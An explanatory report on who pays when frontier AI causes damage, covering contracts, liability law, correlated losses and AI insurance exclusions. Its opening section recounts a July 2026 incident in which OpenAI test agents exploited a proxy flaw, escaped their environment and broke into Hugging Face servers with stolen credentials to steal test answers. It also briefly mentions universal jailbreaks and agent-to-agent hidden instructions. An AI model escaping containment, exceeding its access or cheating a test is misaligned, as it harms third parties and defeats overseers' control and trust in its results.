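# Can compulsory insurance, guarantee funds and state backstops cover correlated losses from frontier AI?

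## Who pays today when a frontier AI model causes damage

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If one of their models wrecks a company's records or injures a person, the cost may fall on the developer, a firm that used the model, an insurer, the taxpayer or the victim. For cars, nuclear power and terrorist attacks, many governments have largely settled in advance who pays. They require drivers or plant operators to buy insurance. Some set up guarantee funds, usually financed by a levy on insurers, which compensate victims when no valid policy or solvent insurer can pay or when nobody can find the person responsible. A government may also promise a state backstop, a commitment made beforehand to pay losses above a set level. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have no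 comparable scheme for frontier AI, so who pays depends on contracts, ordinary insurance and general liability law. A break-in in July 2026 showed how much these leave unsettled.

### The Hugging Face break-in

That month OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work and left off the filters it uses in its public products. According to the account OpenAI (2026) published on 21 July, the models had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an in-house proxy. They found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection, and guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. They then broke into Hugging Face's production servers, partly with stolen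 credentials, and took test solutions from its database. About 700 agents (copies of the models working on their own) took part in the attack.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. It had reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI came forward five days after the announcement.

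Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then publicly asked OpenAI for two things, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. He wanted the full record of what the agents had done, so that researchers could study it, and $100 million worth of computing power for Hugging Face's users to build cyber defences. As of late July, OpenAI had not publicly committed to either, and nothing forced it to. Delangue had not sued and said in August that he had no plans to, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

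Hugging Face has cyber insurance, but Rosanes points out in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that most current policies cover intrusions by an unauthorised person or by malicious code that a human attacker deployed. Software that breaks in to cheat on a test, with no human directing it, does not clearly fit either description. Coverage for OpenAI is also unclear, because insurers wrote standard cyber liability policies around the negligence of an identifiable person or company. Neither company has disclosed a claim, and no publicly known contract between them set out who would pay for such an event.

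As far as outsiders can tell, Hugging Face paid for its own clean-up. It could afford to, since *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026) reported a $13 billion acquisition by Nvidia less than two months later. If the same intruders had got into a small clinic's patient records, the clinic would have been in the same legal position but with much less money.

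### How contracts pass the loss along

In the July case, OpenAI both built and ran the models. More often, different parties do these things. A developer trains the model. A deployer, meaning a firm or person that puts the model to use in a product or task, builds something on it, such as an agent that pays invoices. A user, perhaps an accounting office, sets the agent to work. The agent then harms a stranger who agreed to none of this, such as a supplier whose bank details it leaks. One company can hold two of these roles. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill of 2025, defines a deployer to include a developer that operates its own product, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

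Developers write their contracts with customers to limit what they can owe. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI owes a business customer no more than the customer paid it in the twelve months before the event. The agreement also excludes most claims for lost profits and other indirect damages. There are exceptions, chiefly for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also limit liability to the previous twelve months' fees, and expressly apply the limit to claims of negligence and strict product liability.

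These caps formally protect both sides, but they do not apply to indemnities, which are promises to pay the other party's bill if an outsider sues. OpenAI's customers promise to cover any outsider's claim related to the applications they build, while OpenAI mainly promises to cover claims that its service infringes intellectual property. Anthropic asks less of its customers, who cover claims about the data they put in and about uses that break its rules.

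Suppose a software firm paid OpenAI $300,000 over the past year, and the firm's invoicing agent causes $10 million of damage to third parties.

- If the strangers sue the firm and win, the firm can recover at most $300,000 from OpenAI.
- If they sue OpenAI and win, OpenAI can send the bill to the firm under the indemnity, which has no cap.

Unless the firm can prove something like gross negligence, it bears between $9.7 million and all of the $10 million loss. Large customers may well negotiate better terms, and some courts would refuse to enforce parts of the default terms. But those terms put most of the loss on the deployer, which did not train the model and cannot look inside it.

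The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter liability for AI developers, objects to this because smaller firms take on responsibility for a model they have little ability to test or fix. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the same pattern, with risk passing from developers to deployers and from deployers to consumers. (Fathom, which promotes the independent verification bodies that the paper recommends, sponsored it.) The defence of the caps is that a developer selling access for a few cents a request cannot know whether a customer will use the model to draft birthday cards or to run a warehouse, while the customer does know. That is a fair point about misuse and careless deployment, but a much weaker one where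 the fault lies in the model itself.

But a contract binds only the people who sign it. The supplier whose bank details were leaked never accepted a cap and can sue the developer directly if the law gives it a claim.

### Fault and strict liability

Most claims for accidental harm depend on fault, which lawyers in English-speaking countries call negligence. The injured person has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the damage, and that harm of that general sort was foreseeable. Under strict liability, the injured person has to prove the damage and its cause, but not that the defendant was careless. For example, a rock-blasting contractor typically has to pay for a neighbour's broken windows even if the charges were laid carefully.

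The difference between fault and strict liability would matter a great deal in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had loosened the models' restraints and tested them in an environment that turned out to have a way out. The Next Web reports that some security researchers blame the company for failing to isolate the environment properly, but the way out ran through a flaw that nobody had known about. If the law required fault, a court would have to decide what a reasonable AI laboratory would have done in the summer of 2026, with almost no precedent. A court applying strict liability could skip that question and go on to causation and the size of the loss.

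Each new incident makes foreseeability easier to prove, as the Independent Tribune notes, but it may not make carelessness easier to prove. The Future of Life Institute argues that victims cannot show negligence when a few laboratories hold the evidence about training and safety choices. Its model bill would therefore make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Developers can answer that deployers' choices also shape a model's behaviour, so strict liability for developers alone would sometimes hold the wrong party responsible.

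Product liability, the law on defective goods, falls somewhere between negligence and strict liability. In the United States it is only partly strict, though people often describe it as strict. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential 1998 guide for judges, moved design defect claims to a weighing of risks against usefulness, which works more like negligence. Damage caused by how a developer trained a model looks more like the result of a design defect than of a manufacturing error.

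### The law in late 2026

**United States.** No federal statute settles who is liable for what an AI agent does, and people who suffer harm rely mainly on state tort law, which lets them sue for damages. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer liability under existing law to new rules. However, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports few precedents on who owes damages for rogue agents or how careful developers have to be. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible.

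Paul Ohm of Georgetown University was more hopeful at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, saying that the common law, which judges develop case by case, is flexible enough to reach AI companies in civil suits (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). The two positions are still fairly close, because Ohm also conceded that hacking laws may fail when there is no human intent to prove, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

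The federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes intentional access. In *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's note to clients, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether it covers a company whose agent broke in without instruction. No court has ruled on that. On 5 August an appeals court found Amazon unlikely to succeed under the statute against Perplexity, an AI search company whose agents had entered Amazon customers' accounts, but those agents were working for human users.

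California's Assembly Bill 316, signed in 2025, stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. They can still argue that their conduct did not cause the injury, or that others share the blame. The law may get an early test. On 29 September an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in a California court over the Hugging Face break-in. The group wants an order restraining OpenAI's practices (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Such an order would not reimburse Hugging Face's costs.

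Congress had competing proposals by October. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable, in civil and criminal law, for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. As Hawley outlined the plan, liability would require reckless design or deployment. Under Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, however, developers would owe damages even if they had taken reasonable care.

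**European Union.** In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have kept the fault rule but made claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a proven fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

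The EU still has the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. Courts may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. For harm to individuals, this improves on the American position. But only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. A company in Hugging Face's place could not claim under it, whereas the withdrawn directive would have helped companies too.

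National law covers some of the remainder. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

**United Kingdom.** Britain has no general AI liability statute. Victims can sue in negligence or under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability for defective products. That Act was written with physical goods in mind, and it is uncertain whether it covers standalone software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, began reviewing product liability in 2025. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, identifies a possible gap in criminal law under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, where it is unclear whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do real cyber harm should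 be an offence.

### From owing to paying

Victims who win in court can collect only what the defendant is able to pay. A company is judgment-proof when it owes more in damages than its assets can cover, and the excess does not deter it. For example, a hypothetical start-up with $2 million in assets might deploy an AI agent with a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $50 million of damage. If that damage occurred, the victims would recover $2 million, or 4% of their losses.

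The start-up also has too little incentive to prevent the damage. The expected damage is $500,000 a year, so a safeguard that costs $100,000 a year and removes the danger is worth buying. But the start-up can lose only its $2 million, which makes its own expected loss $20,000 a year. If it considers only its own finances, it will go without the safeguard. Strict liability doesn't help, because the start-up already expects to lose everything if the damage occurs. A frontier AI developer has far more to lose, but a big enough disaster would put it in the same position.

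Insurance is the usual remedy. The policyholder pays a premium, and the insurer covers certain losses. The policyholder bears the first part of a covered loss, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to the policy's limit. With a $100,000 deductible and a $5 million limit, the insurer pays $5 million of an $8 million loss and the policyholder pays $3 million.

Insurers can make such promises because they pool risks. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 in 100 chance of a $1 million loss in any year, and the losses are independent of one another. No firm can predict whether it will have a loss, but an insurer that covers them all can expect about ten a year. If it charges each firm $13,000 and holds $4 million of its own capital, it can pay for seventeen. Leaving aside its running costs, it will fall short in roughly one year in seventy. It can reduce that risk by buying reinsurance,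 which is insurance for insurers.

A liability insurer pays only if its policyholder is legally liable, so every gap in the law described above is also a gap in liability cover. Many US insurers have sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

Even with clear law and willing insurers, frontier AI would strain this system. Thousands of deployers build on the same few models, so one flaw could cause losses for all of them in the same week. Insurers call such losses correlated, and call their exposure to them accumulation risk. The calculation for the 1,000 firms assumes there are no correlated losses. A tail loss, meaning a rare loss far larger than the usual one, could also exceed all the insurance a developer can buy, and then the developer's own assets.

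The remaining difficulty is identifying who was responsible. Hugging Face did not know for five days whose agents had broken in, and a victim may have to notify its insurer and the authorities before it finds out, as Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* observes. Hugging Face found out because OpenAI came forward. If the operator had been someone running a downloaded model from a rented server, with no reason to come forward, Hugging Face might have had no defendant to sue and no liability insurer to seek compensation from.

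## Why losses that strike together defeat ordinary insurance

Even if everyone agrees whose model caused the damage and the law is clear about who owes what, the victims still need an insurer that can pay them all. If one flaw produces thousands of claims at once, selling more policies does not make the insurer safer, and the price of cover can more than double even though the average loss is the same.

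### The arithmetic of pooling

Pooling steadies the average loss only to the extent that the losses are independent. The variance of a loss, its average squared distance from the mean, measures how much the loss swings. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, gives the size of a typical swing in dollars. The correlation between two losses is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

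Take n policies, each with a loss of variance s², and let every pair of losses have correlation r. The variance of the total is the n individual variances added up, plus r·s² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss per policy:

s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

If r is zero, the variance is s²/n, which shrinks towards zero as the insurer sells more policies. If r is above zero, only the second term shrinks, so the variance never falls below r·s².

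Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers, each with a 1 in 100 chance of a $10 million loss every year. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, costing $1 billion, or $100,000 per deployer. European regulators require insurers to hold enough money to cover their losses in 99.5% of years, or all but the worst year in 200. If the losses are independent, the insurer must be able to pay about 126 claims, which cost $1.26 billion. Premiums cover the expected $1 billion, and investors' capital has to cover the other $260 million. If investors want a return of 8% a year on that capital, the insurer has to pay them about $21 million a year, or $2,000 per deployer. The premium is therefore about $102,000 before running costs.

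Now suppose that many of the deployers use the same model, and that once in 100 years, on average, it fails in a way that costs 20% of all deployers $10 million each. To keep the comparison fair, lower each deployer's ordinary risk to about 0.8%, so that expected claims are still $1 billion a year. The failure hits 2,000 deployers at once and costs $20 billion. Because it has a 1% chance of happening, the 99.5% year is now a year in which the model fails. The insurer needs about $19 billion on top of its premiums, and at 8% that capital costs $1.52 billion a year, which is more than the claims themselves. The premium rises to about $252,000. (Ordinary claims in the same year would add a little more.)

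| Illustrative pool | Expected claims | 99.5% year | Capital needed | Premium per deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 deployers, independent losses | $1bn | $1.26bn | $0.26bn | $102,000 |
| 100,000 deployers, independent losses | $10bn | $10.8bn | $0.8bn | $100,700 |
| 10,000 deployers, shared model | $1bn | $20bn | $19bn | $252,000 |
| 100,000 deployers, shared model | $10bn | $200bn | $190bn | $252,000 |

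When losses are independent, a pool ten times as large needs only about three times the capital, so the cost per deployer falls. When deployers share a model, the larger pool needs ten times the capital, and no one's premium falls. Jaffee explains in *Commentary* that the economist David Cummins showed that the capital needed per policy approaches zero as an insurer adds independent risks, but not when the risks are correlated.

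The correlation in the example is only about 0.04, roughly the square of the 20% share that the failure hits, and is too small to notice by comparing two deployers' loss records. Flood claims in different American counties have about the same average correlation. In *The Unholy Trinity*, Kousky and Cooke call such small links micro-correlations. They list them with fat tails (very large losses are more common than one would expect) and tail dependence (extreme losses tend to happen together) as features that make a risk hard to insure. With a correlation of 0.04, the formula gives the average loss per deployer a standard deviation of about $200,000, twice the expected loss, no matter how large the pool is.

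The 99.5% rule also does not require insurers to hold capital for failures rarer than once in 200 years. If the shared failure came once in 250 years rather than once in 100, the insurer could meet the rule with about a quarter of a billion dollars of capital and charge roughly $102,000, but it would go bankrupt when the model failed. A low premium may therefore mean that the insurer has solved the problem of correlated losses, or that it has left them out.

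### Spreading the loss over years

An insurer can spread a loss over many years only if it can survive a failure that comes early. A $20 billion failure once a century costs $200 million a year on average, or $20,000 per deployer, and an insurer could put that much aside every year. But the failure is as likely in the first year as in the hundredth. After five years the insurer would have saved $1 billion, and there is about a 5% chance that the failure would already have happened.

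Jaffee and Russell's *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks* attributes the failure of American earthquake, flood and hurricane insurance markets mainly to a mismatch in timing. Premiums arrive smoothly but losses don't, so an insurer needs enough money to cover a large loss from the day it sells its first policy. American rules made this harder. According to Reimer's synopsis of the paper, accounting standards did not let insurers irrevocably set money aside for a catastrophe that had not yet happened, and the tax authorities taxed the profits they kept for that purpose. Insurers with large cash reserves were also tempting takeover targets for buyers who wanted to use the money for something else.

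The record of catastrophe insurance fits this account. *Should Governments Provide Catastrophe Insurance?* (Jaffee and Russell, 2005) points out that private cover against each major American catastrophe was once easy to buy, often very cheaply, and disappeared soon after a disaster. Flood cover disappeared after the Mississippi floods of 1927, hurricane cover in Florida after Hurricane Andrew, and terrorism cover after the attacks of September 2001. Reimer reports that after the Northridge earthquake of 1994, 93% of insurers either left the California home insurance market or strictly limited what they would sell.

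Jaffee and Russell find this puzzling, and their reasons are the best case against the pessimistic reading of the table. A $50 billion flood that comes once in 100 years has an expected cost of $500 million a year, and American property and casualty insurers could draw on about $400 billion at the time. By this reasoning, a disaster should raise the price of cover but not end its sale. They suspect that something like panic is involved, and that new investors also worry their money will go to pay old claims. They propose that the government lend to insurers at market rates after a catastrophe, as a central bank lends to a bank during a run.

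In the worked example, such a loan would spare the insurer from holding $19 billion in advance. But the insurer would have to repay the loan out of later premiums, so a new insurer with no debt could undercut it. Loans would work better if customers could not leave.

### Why insurers do not simply swap risks

An insurer exposed to Florida hurricanes can pass part of that risk to a reinsurer that also covers Japanese earthquakes, and the two rarely happen in the same year. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden's *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* shows that this kind of risk sharing may never start, even when the market as a whole has enough capital to share all the risk. The result applies when possible losses are very large and insurers have limited liability, meaning their owners can lose only what they put in.

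A made-up case shows how such a trap can arise. An insurer with $10 billion of capital covers a risk that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $30 billion loss, so it fails about one year in 100. It then swaps half of that risk for half of another insurer's unrelated risk of the same size. Either event now costs it $15 billion, still more than its capital, so it fails about twice as often. If four insurers swap quarters, a single event costs each of them only $7.5 billion, and they fail only when at least two events happen in the same year, about one year in 1,700. Sharing makes failure less likely only once enough insurers have joined, and the first to try it may be worse off. The paper therefore suggests a possible role for a central agency that gets insurers to move together.

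AI makes the trap worse because the example depends on four unrelated catastrophes. Reinsurers can find unrelated catastrophes by covering different regions, but a flaw in a widely used AI model would cause losses in Florida and Japan on the same day.

Jaffee sees reason for optimism because investors can hold small stakes in many insurers. In theory, they should not charge much extra for bearing catastrophes, which are mostly unrelated to the rest of the economy. On this view, insurers avoid catastrophe cover partly because their managers fear for their own jobs. Warren Buffett's companies and the Lloyd's of London market, which are organised differently, have been willing to sell it. Insurers also don't need a long loss record to offer cover, since they insured telecommunications satellites from the first launch.

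If Jaffee is right, 8% is too high a cost of capital to assume. At 4%, the premium in the shared-model example falls from $252,000 to $176,000. That is still much more than $102,000, but more deployers might pay it.

The argument fits earthquakes better than AI. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that, since ChatGPT launched, the leading AI-related companies have accounted for roughly three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance.) A disaster that shook confidence in AI could therefore cut the value of insurers' own investments just as the claims came in. Investors would want to be paid for that risk, and 8% may even be too low.

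### What AI deployers have in common

The 20% in the worked example stands for a shared cause, and AI has several.

The most obvious reason losses could strike together is that most deployments rely on a small number of models. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If the three had equal shares, each would supply more than a quarter, so a failure at one could reach 20% of deployers without being extreme. It is a much stronger assumption that each of those deployers would lose $10 million. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because many people found it sycophantic, for example in the way it reinforced users' delusions. The change reached users together, but most of them had no loss to claim for.

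Deployers also share suppliers further down the supply chain. Three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on, and one application can serve thousands of firms. Researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer records from every agent built on Agentforce, a product of the software company Salesforce.

Using many copies of one AI agent adds to the problem. A trick that fools one of a company's 1,000 clerks will not fool them all, because they are different people. If the company replaces them with 1,000 copies of one agent, a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest. An update can change every copy overnight, faster than any training course changes a workforce. Copies can also act together, as about 700 agents did in the Hugging Face break-in.

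Spreading its exposure across several AI providers would not protect an insurer against an attack that works on all of them. Researchers have demonstrated universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards of many models, and hidden instructions that spread from one agent to another. They have also found weaknesses in the Model Context Protocol, a near-universal standard for connecting agents to tools and data. None of these has yet caused a major loss. Agents from different companies could also set each other off, much as trading programs have done in stock market crashes.

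Losses can become correlated even without a technical failure. One appeal court ruling that widens developers' or deployers' liability would raise expected claims on thousands of policies at once. Trout and colleagues attribute part of the near-collapse of American liability insurance in the 1980s to unforeseen changes in legal doctrine.

Losses may be less correlated than this suggests. Each provider runs several families of models, which fail in different ways. Most companies that build applications keep a second provider ready, and developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, so an undiscovered flaw may not last long. But a backup provider mainly protects against outages. If an agent has already sent money to a thief or deleted a client's records, switching to another model does not recover the money or the records.

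Nobody knows the combined effect of these considerations, because nobody systematically tracks which policyholders depend on which models. CSIS concludes that no insurer has yet credibly priced the risk from provider concentration, which it compares to the risk from terrorism or a pandemic. For now, insurers rely on exclusions and low coverage limits.

### Failures in shared software

The nearest thing to a measured example came from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and the crashes disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. Trout and colleagues estimated American losses at tens of billions of dollars.

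Parametrix, a firm that models outages for insurers, estimated at the time that the outage had hit about a quarter of the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, and cost those companies $5.4 billion directly. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that. The insurance market came through easily because high deductibles and low limits left policyholders with most of the loss. The share of companies hit was close to the 20% in the worked example. The average loss, about $44 million, was well above the example's $10 million, though these companies are far larger than most deployers.

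CrowdStrike's update was an accident, but AI can now find flaws in shared software that an attacker could exploit on purpose. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic held back a public release and gave operators of critical infrastructure early access so they could patch their systems. Trout and colleagues report that, with the model's help, Firefox's maker Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025.

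The figures on model providers do not include this kind of exposure. Suppose an attacker with a similar model found an unpatched flaw in software that runs most of the world's websites. A bakery with one of those websites would be exposed to an AI-enabled attack even if it had never used AI. An insurer that refused to cover any AI deployer would still have correlated exposure to AI through its ordinary cyber policies.

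### How large the loss could be

Researchers have developed loss scenarios further for cyber attacks than for AI. In 2023 Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published a scenario in which an attack on a major financial payments system disrupts business worldwide. They estimated that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, with a range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion depending on severity. These figures measure lost economic output, and insurance would pay for only a small part of it.

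No comparable model exists for AI, and Trout and colleagues call on risk modellers and regulators to build one. They roughly estimate that a disaster causing about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce American output by several trillion dollars over five years. This estimate assumes an economic slowdown, in which insurers might withdraw cover, companies stop adopting AI, regulators clamp down or investors pull out.

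Their own figures for the September 2001 attacks are a reason for caution. In 2026 dollars, they put the direct loss of life and property at about $56 billion and the total cost, including lost output, at about $150 billion, which is less than three times the direct loss. In the AI scenario, the total would have to be at least 20 times the direct loss. The size of the AI investment boom might justify that, but the estimate then depends largely on a stock market crash, and a company that sells AI insurance benefits when buyers take the gap seriously.

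Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide some cover for losses below about $50 billion, though catastrophes in the tens of billions would strain them. They expect virtually no private cover for larger losses. The exact threshold is a judgement, but losses that have a ceiling do differ from losses that don't.

The insurer's loss from a shared-model failure is capped at $100 billion, which it would owe if all 10,000 deployers lost the full $10 million. It could lower that cap by selling smaller limits or fewer policies. It has to raise $19 billion and pay those who supply it, so the obstacle is the price of cover. Many deployers would rather go uninsured than pay two and a half times their expected loss, particularly if they are judgment-proof and have little to lose.

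If someone used AI to start a pandemic, most victims would have no policy that covered it, and policy limits would cap what insurers paid but not the harm. Trout and colleagues put the American cost of COVID-19 at about $20 trillion in 2026 dollars, 50 times what Jaffee and Russell counted as available to American property and casualty insurers in 2005. Even a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of such a loss has an expected cost of $20 billion a year. A rich country could pay a premium of that size, but nobody could hold $20 trillion ready to pay the claim. A government could borrow the money and spread repayment over decades, but taxpayers would still bear the loss.

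## What private insurers and investors will cover for frontier AI

Private insurers would not cover losses on the scale of a pandemic, and their cover for frontier AI runs out at far smaller losses. CSIS puts the visible limit for a single developer in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and at least one developer has already had a bill several times larger.

### What the developers can call on

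In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks through Aon, an insurance broker. The figure is only a rough guide, because it is a maximum and came from unnamed people familiar with the policy. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity (the capital that insurers and reinsurers are willing to commit to one kind of risk) for companies that supply AI models. The industry has the money, since a single large company can buy several billion dollars of property cover, but it will not commit much of it to frontier AI.

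Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over its training data, five times OpenAI's reported maximum insurance cover. Anthropic's insurance did not pay the whole amount, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (EconoFact, 2026) reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money for legal claims because they cannot buy enough cover.

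When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, it told investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It also warned that one insurer, or the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list dangers broadly in these documents, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast. But it agrees with what Aon says from the insurance side of the market.

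A developer has only its own money to pay for losses that exceed its insurance. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, so how much it could pay after a disaster would depend heavily on whether investors were still willing to fund it, and they would be least willing then.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly looked at setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the one company it insures. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks. A captive can set money aside before a loss, and it can buy reinsurance. However, it has only one policyholder, so it pools nothing. If OpenAI put $1 billion into a captive and then caused $1 billion of damage, OpenAI would have paid for all of it. (A mutual owned by several developers would spread the loss a little further.)

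### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Deployers have mostly relied on policies that were not designed for AI. Insurers call it silent cover when a policy pays for an AI loss only because its wording does not exclude it, and the insurer did not price the risk. Fenwick, a law firm, gives the example of a cyber policy that pays for a data breach involving an AI system.

The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, surveyed 600 business customers in the six largest insurance markets. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large firms believed they already had cover for generative AI risks. Many may be right for now, but insurers are rewriting the policies.

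The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms on which most American general liability insurers build. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
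- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that deals with products and completed work.

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons (2026) notes in *Arising Out of AI?* that the definition includes any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content, including computer code. Practically every frontier model would meet that definition. In July the office confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

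More than 60 American property and casualty insurers, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of the requests The Information examined. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026), written for insurance agents, gives a lower approval rate of just over 41% for filings made between January and late April, but a refusal rate of under 1%. If the remaining filings were still pending, regulators had approved about 98% of those they had decided.

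An approved exclusion may not appear in any policy. Insurers often file forms to keep their options open, and AIG has said that it has no current plans to use its own. The Verisk executive who helped write the standard forms told Jergler in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Rosanes (2026) reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that 2,369 generative AI exclusion records were in force by August, and that no state-licensed insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover. The figure is a count of records, not of affected businesses.

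About 40% of the generative AI exclusions that Big "I" describes applied to umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a business has used up the limit of its main policy. Insurers are therefore withdrawing first from the largest losses, where victims have the fewest other sources of compensation.

Some insurers have gone well beyond the standard wording. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one exclusion that reaches any claim "in any way involving any actual or alleged use" of generative AI by the policyholder. Suppose a hotel guest slips on a wet floor and sues, and the guest's lawyer mentions that a chatbot drew up the cleaning rota. The insurer could argue that the policy covers neither the injury nor the hotel's legal costs. A court might well read the clause more narrowly, but the hotel would have to pay lawyers to contest it. *Broad AI Exclusions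 in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

A narrower exclusion, such as one for AI-assisted attacks, could leave most of the insurer's exposure in place. After a ransomware attack, nobody may be able to prove whether the attackers used AI, and American courts generally expect an insurer to prove that an exclusion applies.

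The case for exclusions is stronger than the hotel example suggests. An insurer with silent cover is exposed to the shared-model failure in the previous section's worked example, but has collected no premium for it and holds no capital against it. According to CSIS, a July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which itself sells explicit AI cover, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. Removing silent cover makes insurers safer but doesn't reduce the damage, which then falls on the policyholder or the victim.

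### What the specialist policies pay for

A few insurers now sell cover that names AI expressly. CSIS and the Geneva Association describe several of these policies.

| Seller | What the policy responds to | Reported limit per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | An AI system's performance falls below a level agreed in advance | None reported |
| Armilla | Legal costs and damages when an AI system makes errors or underperforms | $25 million |
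| AIUC | Losses from an AI system that the company has first tested and certified | $50 million |
| Testudo | A lawsuit over the customer's use of generative AI | None reported |
| PICC, China | A claim that AI-generated content infringed copyright or harmed someone's reputation | None reported |

What triggers a payout matters as much as the policy limit. Munich Re and a customer might agree, for example, that a tool for reading invoices will make mistakes on no more than 2% of them. If the measured rate rises to 5%, Munich Re pays for the customer's financial loss without anyone having to sue. That works for a narrow task with a right answer, but it is hard to see what error rate would describe a general-purpose agent that breaks into a stranger's servers.

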